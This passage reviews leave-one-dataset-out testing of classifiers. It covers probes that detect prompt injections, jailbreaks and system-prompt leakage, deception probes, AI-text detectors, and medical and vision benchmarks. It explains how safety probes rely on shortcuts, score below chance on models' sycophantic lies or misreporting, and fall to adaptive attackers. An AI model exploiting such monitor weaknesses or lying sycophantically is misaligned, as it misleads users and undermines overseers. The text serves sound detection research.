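These features also allowed Fomin to look for shortcuts one at a time. A probe trained on all the datasets gives feature j a weight w_j. The probe trained without dataset i gives it a weight w_j^(−i). The feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe is trained on all the datasets, 1.9 in most folds and 0.1 in the fold that leaves out Mosscap. Retention uses the fold where the weight falls furthest, so here it is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset accounts for the weight. A negative retention means that the feature counted towards "malicious" in one probe and towards "benign" in another.

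Among the 50 features with the largest weights, Fomin flagged those with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which were 14 (28%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Measuring retention can identify unreliable features that a comparison of activation rates would miss. Six of the 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack, but one of them kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out of training.

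However, a feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap accounts for six of the flagged features and is also almost the only source of password-extraction prompts, so a feature that correctly detects attempts to extract a password would lose much of its weight if the probe were trained without Mosscap.

### What happened when researchers removed the cues

If the flagged features caused the gap, removing them should raise the score on held-out datasets. Fomin removed them all, and the average AUC on the datasets with both labels barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. The score rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin infers that other features carry the same information, and so does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The test removed only the features that the retention measure flagged, and the thousands that remain may identify the datasets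 just as well.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies:

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best tell datasets apart | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of their dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
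| Train against a network that tries to name the dataset (DANN) | +0.4 |
| Remove the flagged features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap, which is consistent with how specialised algorithms have done on image benchmarks. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, and the DANN results varied widely between runs. The main probe already balanced the two classes, so the class-balancing row was bound to be near zero.

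Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets is the most informative test because it has a control, in which removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify datasets must therefore also carry information that the probe needs to detect attacks, and a remedy that deletes everything specific to a dataset will delete some of that information too. Removing these directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

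To test which cues a probe uses, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one benign one. Accuracy on new prompts from the same pair was above 98%. On unseen datasets, the probes caught 0% to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They were right on 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, a benign dataset, so they were labelling most unfamiliar prompts benign.

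Wang and colleagues then rewrote malicious prompts to ask for something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of them as harmless. Paraphrasing the same harmless requests raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%, so the probes were responding largely to a style of phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

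Training in this design does little to make a probe learn more than style, because all its malicious prompts come from one dataset and share a style. Fomin's probes, trained on 16 datasets at a time, caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts, at least twice the rate in any of Wang and colleagues' tests. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that varied training data reduces reliance on style.

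Shared templates can also inflate a detector's accuracy within a single dataset. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when three types of attack were missing from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

### Datasets that contain only one label

One-class datasets also make the scores hard to interpret. Fomin's 0.912 is a pooled AUC, and the 17 probes' outputs may not share a scale. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran LODO on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts and five probe designs. Only seven datasets had both labels, and so a separate AUC. The average of these seven AUCs was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design, compared with 0.998 for a linear probe in ordinary cross-validation. Pooling the same seven folds gave AUCs between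 0.75 and 0.85. One design averaged 0.844 within folds but 0.747 when pooled, so its outputs were on different scales in different folds.

Part of a pooled gap may therefore come from mismatched score scales, which a user could correct with some labelled prompts of their own. Fomin found that the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so the usual 0.5 suits few of them. But much of the loss remains even when the threshold is chosen separately for each held-out dataset. David and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of benign prompts were flagged. Their linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in ordinary cross-validation and an average of 38.9% in the seven LODO folds. Most users need a low false-alarm rate, because when a detector checks every message, most of the messages will be harmless.

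A one-class fold can also make a bad detector look good. InjecAgent consists of conversations in which the model uses software tools, and all of them are malicious. A probe that flagged every conversation involving a tool would score 100%. Fomin's collection had no benign tool-use dataset to reveal this, but David and colleagues added two. Their linear probe caught every prompt in InjecAgent but also flagged 99.6% of the harmless conversations in one of the new datasets and 92.7% in the other. The 98.9% in Fomin's study is therefore weak evidence that the probe recognised the attacks.

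David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts. This gives an AUC for all nine datasets that contain attacks, instead of only the four that have both malicious and benign prompts. Differences in scale between folds remain, so David and Fomin trust differences between methods more than the absolute scores.

They used this measure to test a change that takes little extra computation. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and the probe used the activations at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B this raised the average AUC from 0.898 to 0.936. Across three models, 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset improved. Replacing the labels "malicious" and "benign" with "A" and "B" gave nearly the same gain in AUC, 3.6 points instead of 3.8. At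 a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the meaningful labels raised the share of attacks caught by 19.6 points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4.

A test can also hold out only the attacks and not the benign prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, leaving one of four attack families out of training at a time. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms, but the benign test prompts came from the same pool as the benign training prompts. A detector that learned to recognize this pool and flagged everything else would get the same result.

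### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers also train probes to tell whether a model's statement is true or whether the model is lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one for each of five kinds of true and false statement, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUC on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the other four.

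The same probes scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general representation of truth, which probes trained on a single dataset fail to find.

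That joint probe was trained on both kinds of lying, so its score does not show that it would detect a third. Probes trained on four of the kinds of statement and tested on sycophancy are a better guide. They scored 0.62 on the assistant model and 0.74 on the base model it was trained from. Ying and colleagues suggest that the further training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in the model's activations.

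A probe can do much worse than chance on a new dataset. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), deception probes had an AUC of 0.12 to 0.16 on a dataset in which models misreport what they know for safety reasons. Reversing the probes' outputs would give 0.84 to 0.88, so the activations contained information that could identify the misreporting. However, a user would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the outputs should be reversed.

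*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues against looking for a universal detector. It compares 2,000 probes on ten deception datasets. Prompts designed around particular types of deception raised the average AUC by 0.108, and different prompts worked better on different datasets. This helps an organisation that knows which type of deception to look for, but nobody can choose the right prompt for a type they haven't thought of.

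Some tests found only a small gap. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, and tested them on two other question sets. An ordinary probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong, so if wrong answers in TriviaQA tend to be longer, it can use length as a shortcut.

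Their alternative adds the word "True" or "False" after each answer and has the probe classify whether that word is correct. The word is correct when "True" follows a right answer or "False" follows a wrong one. The four combinations are equally common, so neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label by itself. The table gives the AUC of each kind of probe.

| Language model | Training labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval (unseen) | PopQA (unseen) |
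|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | True/False added | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | True/False added | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Right or wrong | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | True/False added | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Right or wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The new labels did better in five of the six tests on unseen datasets. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe even scored higher on HaluEval than on new TriviaQA questions. Bhandari and colleagues attribute these results to removing shortcuts. The Gemma and Llama results fit that explanation, because the ordinary probes for those models did better on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere.

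However, the new labels do not remove every shortcut. If long answers are usually wrong, a probe can still learn that "long" followed by "False" means agreement, because these probes are small neural networks, which can learn such combinations. The two kinds of probe also use activations from different positions in the text, as Bhandari and colleagues point out, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The detector with the smallest gap has an AUC of about 0.7 and makes many mistakes even on familiar questions.

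### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text can be applied to kinds of writing or language models that were not in its training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) tests both cases with a classifier that uses 284 measures of a text, such as the variety of its vocabulary. The data cover ten kinds of text and 30 language models from seven families. Results are given as macro F1, which combines precision and recall for human and AI texts and has a maximum of 1.

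| What training left out | Mean F1 when training included only it | Mean F1 when training left it out | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of text | 0.903 | 0.800 | Short stories (ROCStories), 0.931 to 0.698 | Scientific writing (SciGen), 0.913 to 0.925 |
| One family of models | 0.741 | 0.624 | EleutherAI, 0.881 to 0.527 | OpenAI, 0.555 to 0.610 |

The two rises show that data from other domains can be better for training than data from the target domain. The comparison classifier for OpenAI trained only on texts from OpenAI models, while the held-out version had AI texts from six other families. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects the amount and variety of training data as well as the effect of an unseen domain.

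When El Attar and colleagues left out a kind of text and a family of models together, the average F1 fell to 0.602, but the AUC was still 0.951. The classifier ranked texts almost correctly, but its threshold for separating human from AI text was wrong. As with the prompt probes, some labelled examples from the new source could correct much of that error.

In a further test on four new kinds of text by two newer models, the full classifier scored 0.811, while a version with only the three vocabulary measures scored 0.894. El Attar and colleagues learned that the smaller version did better only by running this test, so a developer could not have counted on it beforehand. But the vocabulary measures had also mattered most in the within-distribution test, where removing them lowered the score by 14.3 points.

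Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that detectors could use formatting as a shortcut in several collections of scientific texts. The human documents still had the line breaks of the original PDFs, while the AI documents were single blocks of text. A logistic regression on 27 superficial features reached an F1 between 0.833 and 0.997 on ten such collections. Changing only the line breaks in AI-written abstracts reversed 20% to 27% of a public detector's correct decisions.

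Adjusting the line breaks to correct for this shortcut raised the F1 of detectors trained on affected data from 0.33 to 0.65 on datasets without the problem. Fomin gained almost nothing by removing flagged features, perhaps because prompt datasets differ from one another in many small ways and no single cue accounts for the gap.

### Which datasets are in the collection, and who writes the next one

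A LODO score depends on which datasets a researcher collects, because a dataset similar to the held-out one may remain in training. Fomin checked this by holding out whole categories. The probe caught 71.1% of harmful requests when either AdvBench or HarmBench was held out and 44.6% when both were. Results for jailbreaks and indirect injections changed by a point or less. Fomin advises choosing datasets that cover different kinds of attack and formatting, though prompts in ordinary use may still differ from all of them.

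Testing on held-out datasets does not measure how well a detector resists an adaptive attacker, who can send a prompt, see whether it gets through, and change it. The prompts in those datasets were written before the detector was trained, by people who were not trying to get past it. Suppose a detector catches 97% of harmful prompts from every new dataset. An attacker who tries 100 different prompts, each with an independent 3% chance of getting through, has a probability of 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts.

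Fomin therefore presents LODO as a measure of distribution shift, where the data change but not in response to the detector, and recommends also testing with adaptive attacks. The paper cites a 2025 study in which Milad Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to get past twelve recent defences.

LLMail comes from a public challenge in which people tried to get injected emails past a set of defences. Fomin's probe caught 71.4% of those emails with the whole dataset held out. This was not an adaptive test of the probe, because the attackers had adapted to the defences in the challenge and had never encountered the probe.

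## Tests across hospitals, cameras and other real-world sources

In the studies of detectors, a held-out dataset stands in for data that nobody has collected yet. To check how well the LODO score predicts performance on such data, a researcher needs another source that plays no part in the LODO procedure, and can then compare the model's score on that source with the LODO score.

### Forecasting performance at a new hospital

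Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, ran this check on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They combined 103,438 recordings from five sources, three in China, one in the United States and one mainly in Germany. Their models had to recognise 16 diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, as well as the heart's ordinary rhythm. For each source in turn, they did the following:

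1. Set the source aside to play the part of a new hospital.
2. Estimate the model's AUC from the other four sources in two ways, by ordinary cross-validation with four random folds and by LODO with one fold per source.
3. Train a final model on all four sources and measure its AUC on the source set aside.
4. Subtract this actual AUC from each estimate, so that a positive error means the estimate was too optimistic.

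The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the error over the five repetitions, for AUC averaged over the diagnoses. ResNet and the transformer use the ECG signal itself, while the other two models mostly use 20 measurements taken from it.

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation: mean error | Standard deviation | LODO: mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
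| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.026 |

Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC at a new source by 0.04 to 0.11 on average. Leave-one-domain-out estimates had a mean error close to zero for three of the four models.

The design nearly guarantees that second result. Over the five repetitions, the LODO estimates and the actual scores cover each source equally often, so differences in difficulty between sources cancel out in the mean error. Because the LODO models trained on three sources and the final models on four, the mean error mostly measures the gain from a fourth training source, which was 0.03 for the transformer and almost nothing for the others. With only two or three hospitals, leaving one out removes much more of the variety in the training data,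 and Leinonen and colleagues warn that LODO can then be too pessimistic.

A single hospital can't rely on errors cancelling out, so the standard deviation matters more to it than the mean error. The root mean square error combines the two into one typical error. LODO had the lower typical error for all four models, but its advantage was large for XGBoost (0.026 against 0.076) and negligible for the transformer (0.045 against 0.048). Both methods were poor for ResNet (0.137 against 0.159). With a typical error of 0.137, if LODO gave an AUC of 0.85, the AUC at the new hospital could easily be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.99.

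The bias is larger for hospitals that have only their own data. Leinonen and colleagues also trained each model on one source, cross-validated it there and tested it on the other four. The cross-validation estimate was too high on average in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and training source, by as much as 0.134.

Like Fomin, they trained a classifier to identify the source of each example. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. This quick check can show that sources differ, but it can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

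More than 70% of the recordings came from China, so these error figures are better evidence for a new Chinese hospital than for one elsewhere. Ordinary cross-validation is still the right choice for hospitals that build a model together and use it only on their own future patients.

The problem is worse with fewer sites. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an example with three centres, each with 100 positive and 100 negative examinations. Accuracy is 93.0% when all three centres are mixed and 76.7% when each is left out in turn, with a gap of 32 percentage points between the best and worst centres. Accuracy at a fourth centre could plausibly fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

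*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) trains a model on four hospitals to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days, then tests it on a fifth. To get more information from each held-out hospital, it also measures how much each patient there differs from the patients in the training hospitals. It scores predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

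Because the Brier score is an average over patients, a hospital can estimate a model's overall score by weighting the score for each patient group by that group's share of its patients. Suppose a model scores 0.05 on patients like those in training and 0.15 on unfamiliar ones. A hospital where 10% of patients are unfamiliar should expect 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.06, and one where half are unfamiliar should expect 0.10. This helps only if each group's score stays about the same at the new hospital, which is again an assumption about how similar hospitals are.

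### Licence plates and the choice of model

A hospital or a road operator may care less about a model's exact score than about which model to buy. In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization in License Plate Recognition*, Laroca, Cardoso and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether ordinary splits pick the right one. They trained 12 licence plate recognition models using nine datasets from several countries, first with training images from all the datasets and then with each dataset left out. Both designs used the same test images, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the gap in scores. A reading counted as correct only if every character was right.

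| Test dataset (origin of plates) | Ordinary split (%) | Dataset left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AOLP (Taiwan) | 90.8 | 62.7 |
| EnglishLP (Europe) | 80.4 | 63.6 |
| RodoSol-ALPR (Brazil and Mercosur) | 50.8 | 41.8 |
| SSIG-SegPlate (Brazil) | 94.1 | 93.4 |
| Caltech Cars (United States) | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| OpenALPR-EU (Europe) | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 82.4 | 74.5 |

Most of the errors on left-out datasets came from unfamiliar fonts and from details such as a coat of arms between the characters. This may be why some scores fell much more than others. AOLP was the only dataset with Taiwanese plates, whereas two other collections of Brazilian plates stayed in the training data when SSIG-SegPlate was left out. Neither design trained on OpenALPR-EU, and its score rose because the second design used more images from the other datasets.

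TRBA scored highest on AOLP under the ordinary split, with 99.0%, but fell to 70.0% when AOLP was left out. STAR-Net fell from 96.8% to 79.3%, so it was about 9 points better than TRBA on plates of a new kind. Six different models came first on at least one left-out dataset. CR-NET had the best average in both designs (90.1% and 83.3%), so the ordinary split was a reasonable guide to the best model overall, but a poor guide to which model would do best on a particular new source.

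Leaving the dataset out of training hardly affected the earlier step of finding the plate in the picture. The detector found 99.9% of plates under the ordinary split and 99.5% with the dataset left out.

### When ranking survives and decisions do not

How far a score falls on a new source also depends on how a researcher measures performance. *Beyond the Fold*, the study of facial muscle movements, compares two measures. One is AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks video frames. The other is F1, which depends on the model's yes-or-no decisions. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged frames that really show the movement, with recall, the share of frames showing the movement that the model flags:

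F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The study first measured how much scores vary within one dataset, BP4D+. It split the people at random into three folds, four times, and trained a ResNet-50 for each fold. Changing only which people were in each fold moved F1 by about ±0.065 (a 95% range, averaged over 12 facial movements) and AUC by about ±0.034. For pressing the lips together, a rare movement, F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32.

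The F1 scores of 17 published methods on BP4D+ lie between 0.627 and 0.668, and the study concludes that most of their differences could be noise. The measured ±0.065 doesn't quite support that, because it describes one movement on one fold. A published score averages 12 movements over several folds and should vary less. Gains of 0.01 or less are still doubtful when nobody has repeated the split.

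The study then held out each of five datasets in turn, training one model design on the other four and counting any output above 0.5 as a "yes". For raising the upper lip, F1 was on average 0.472 lower on the held-out dataset than on the training datasets, while AUC was only 0.071 lower. For tightening the eyelids, F1 was 0.386 lower and AUC 0.027 lower.

The clearest case is raising the cheeks, tested on UNBC, a collection of videos of people in pain. The AUC was 0.837, but the F1 was only 0.419. Most of that difference can come from how rare the movement is, since only 11.5% of UNBC's frames show it, compared with almost half of those in BP4D+. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a detector with an AUC of 0.837 can flag about 76% of the frames that show the movement and 24% of those that don't. The table shows the result for 1,000 frames.

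| Frames showing the movement | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 380 | 120 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 115 | 87 | 212 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The detector separates the two kinds of frame equally well in both rows. F1 falls because, when the movement is rare, many more frames can set off a false alarm. On the same assumption, the best possible cut-off would raise F1 only from 0.42 to about 0.47, so recalibration would help little here.

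Recalibration can repair much more when the cut-off is wrong. In GFT, a dataset of people talking in groups, 52.6% of frames show a tightening of the lip corners. The model's F1 was 0.084, which means it flagged fewer than one in ten of those frames. Labelling every frame positive would have given an F1 of 0.69.

A new site can recalibrate in two ways. If it has some labelled examples, it can choose the cut-off that works best on them, as with the prompt detectors. If it knows only how common positive cases are, it can adjust the model's probabilities by multiplying the model's odds by the odds of a positive case at the new site and dividing by the odds in the training data. An output of 0.5 from a model trained on half positive cases becomes 0.115 at a site where 11.5% are positive. This second method assumes that positive cases look the same at the new site as in the training data, and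 that negative cases do too. Neither method changes how the model ranks the cases, so neither can improve a poor AUC.

*Beyond the Fold* presents LODO as a way to remove the randomness of assigning people to folds. LODO does remove it, but as with the prompt datasets, data closely related to the test set can stay in training. The highest scores mostly came from holding out BP4D or BP4D+, two related datasets made by overlapping teams.

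### Fixed test hospitals and cameras

Rotation is expensive. Laroca and colleagues had to train each of their 12 models ten times, and for some models a single run took several days. WILDS, the collection of benchmarks built on real shifts, usually avoids this by fixing which domains are for training, validation and testing. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets, including these two:

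| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find tumour tissue in microscope images | Name the animal in a photograph |
| Training domains | 3 hospitals | 243 automatic cameras |
| Validation domains | 1 other hospital | 32 other cameras |
| Test domains | 1 other hospital | 48 other cameras |
| Measure | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 × 100 |
| ERM, new images from the training domains | 93.2 | 47.0 |
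| ERM, validation domains | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| ERM, test domains | 70.3 | 31.0 |

In Camelyon17, accuracy differed by almost 15 points between the validation and test hospitals, though both were new to the model. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, so its 70.3% accuracy is probably lower than accuracy at a typical new hospital. To check whether its images were simply harder, they moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital. This suggests a hospital may gain more from labelling one slide than from choosing a better algorithm.

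Scores on a single validation hospital were a poor guide for choosing an algorithm. CORAL and IRM both scored 86.2% on that hospital and ERM scored 84.9%, but on the test hospital ERM scored 70.3%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. Using more validation domains does not always solve this problem. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam, which has 32 validation cameras, in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*.

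Validating on new domains still worked at least as well as validating on familiar ones. When Koh and colleagues chose ERM's settings on a validation hospital that was not used for training, it reached 70.3% accuracy on the Camelyon17 test hospital, compared with 65.8% when they chose them on new images from the training hospitals. DomainBed had found the opposite. Koh and colleagues suggest that WILDS differs because its datasets tend to have more domains, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals.

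Rotation and a fixed split differ in three ways:

- **Cost.** Koh and colleagues trained ERM ten times on Camelyon17, because its accuracy on the test hospital varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Rotating through all five hospitals would have taken 50 runs. They did rotate on one dataset, which estimates the wealth of places from satellite images, because training on it is quick.
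- **Precision.** One test hospital gives no information about how much hospitals differ, and rotation would give five results instead of one. With iWildCam, a fixed split is already fairly informative, because Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the test set at random and 48 of them are a sizeable sample of new cameras. Rotation matters most when there are few domains.
- **Overfitting to the test.** Everyone who uses WILDS tests on the same domains, and a public leaderboard ranks the results. A method could rise on Camelyon17 by happening to suit one hospital's way of staining tissue. Koh and colleagues ask developers to keep the test set for their final evaluation. Rotation makes it harder to do well by suiting a single domain, but developers then see results from every domain and have none left that is untouched.

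The third problem grows as a benchmark is reused. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), for example, used the official splits of three WILDS datasets about five years after the benchmark appeared.

The losses in WILDS are also not typical of real shifts, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out a driving dataset, for example, because they found no substantial drop when a model had to list the kinds of object in scenes from new places or in different weather.

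### Simulating a scanner instead of holding one out

Some developers have data from too few sites for either design. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tried to forecast the effect of a shift by generating images. Their generator turns a patient's chest X-ray into one that looks as if a different make of scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the anatomy. It encodes the image as a set of hidden variables, changes the scanner label, and rebuilds the image from the same variables. It can change the patient's recorded sex in the same way.

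They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner, one sex, or one combination of the two. They then measured each classifier's change in average precision, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, first on the simulated images and then on real images of the kind simulated. For comparison, they tried simple distortions such as blurring and higher contrast. The table gives the correlation between the forecast change and the real change.

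| Images | Shift | Generated images | Best simple distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Chest X-rays | Scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.85 | About 0.47 |
| Mammograms | Scanner | 0.69 | Below 0.69 |

For the combined shift, the forecast change in average precision differed from the real change by 0.003 to 0.032 on average. The forecasts were less reliable in the mammogram test, which used AUC to measure how well models graded breast density. They got the direction of the change right in 96% of cases but underestimated its size. For one scanner, their average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 to 0.040 of the simple distortions.

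The correlation of 0.95 comes from 36 classifiers but only four shifts. Much of it could reflect large differences between the four shifts, which are easier to predict than differences between classifiers under the same shift. Stammel and colleagues note that the 36 results are not independent, so they report no significance tests.

Results on the real images were also easier to forecast than results at a new hospital would be. The real images came from the same dataset as the training images, and Stammel and colleagues matched them to the familiar test images by age and how common pneumonia was. A new hospital may differ in its patients, diagnostic habits and scanner all at once, and the generator can change only the attributes it has learned.

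The generator had also trained on images from the target scanner, though without their diagnoses or any images from the test patients. The method therefore needs the same kind of information as domain adaptation, and it can't simulate a scanner that is missing from its training data. It could help a hospital that has collected many images from a new make of scanner but hasn't yet labelled enough of them to test a classifier directly.
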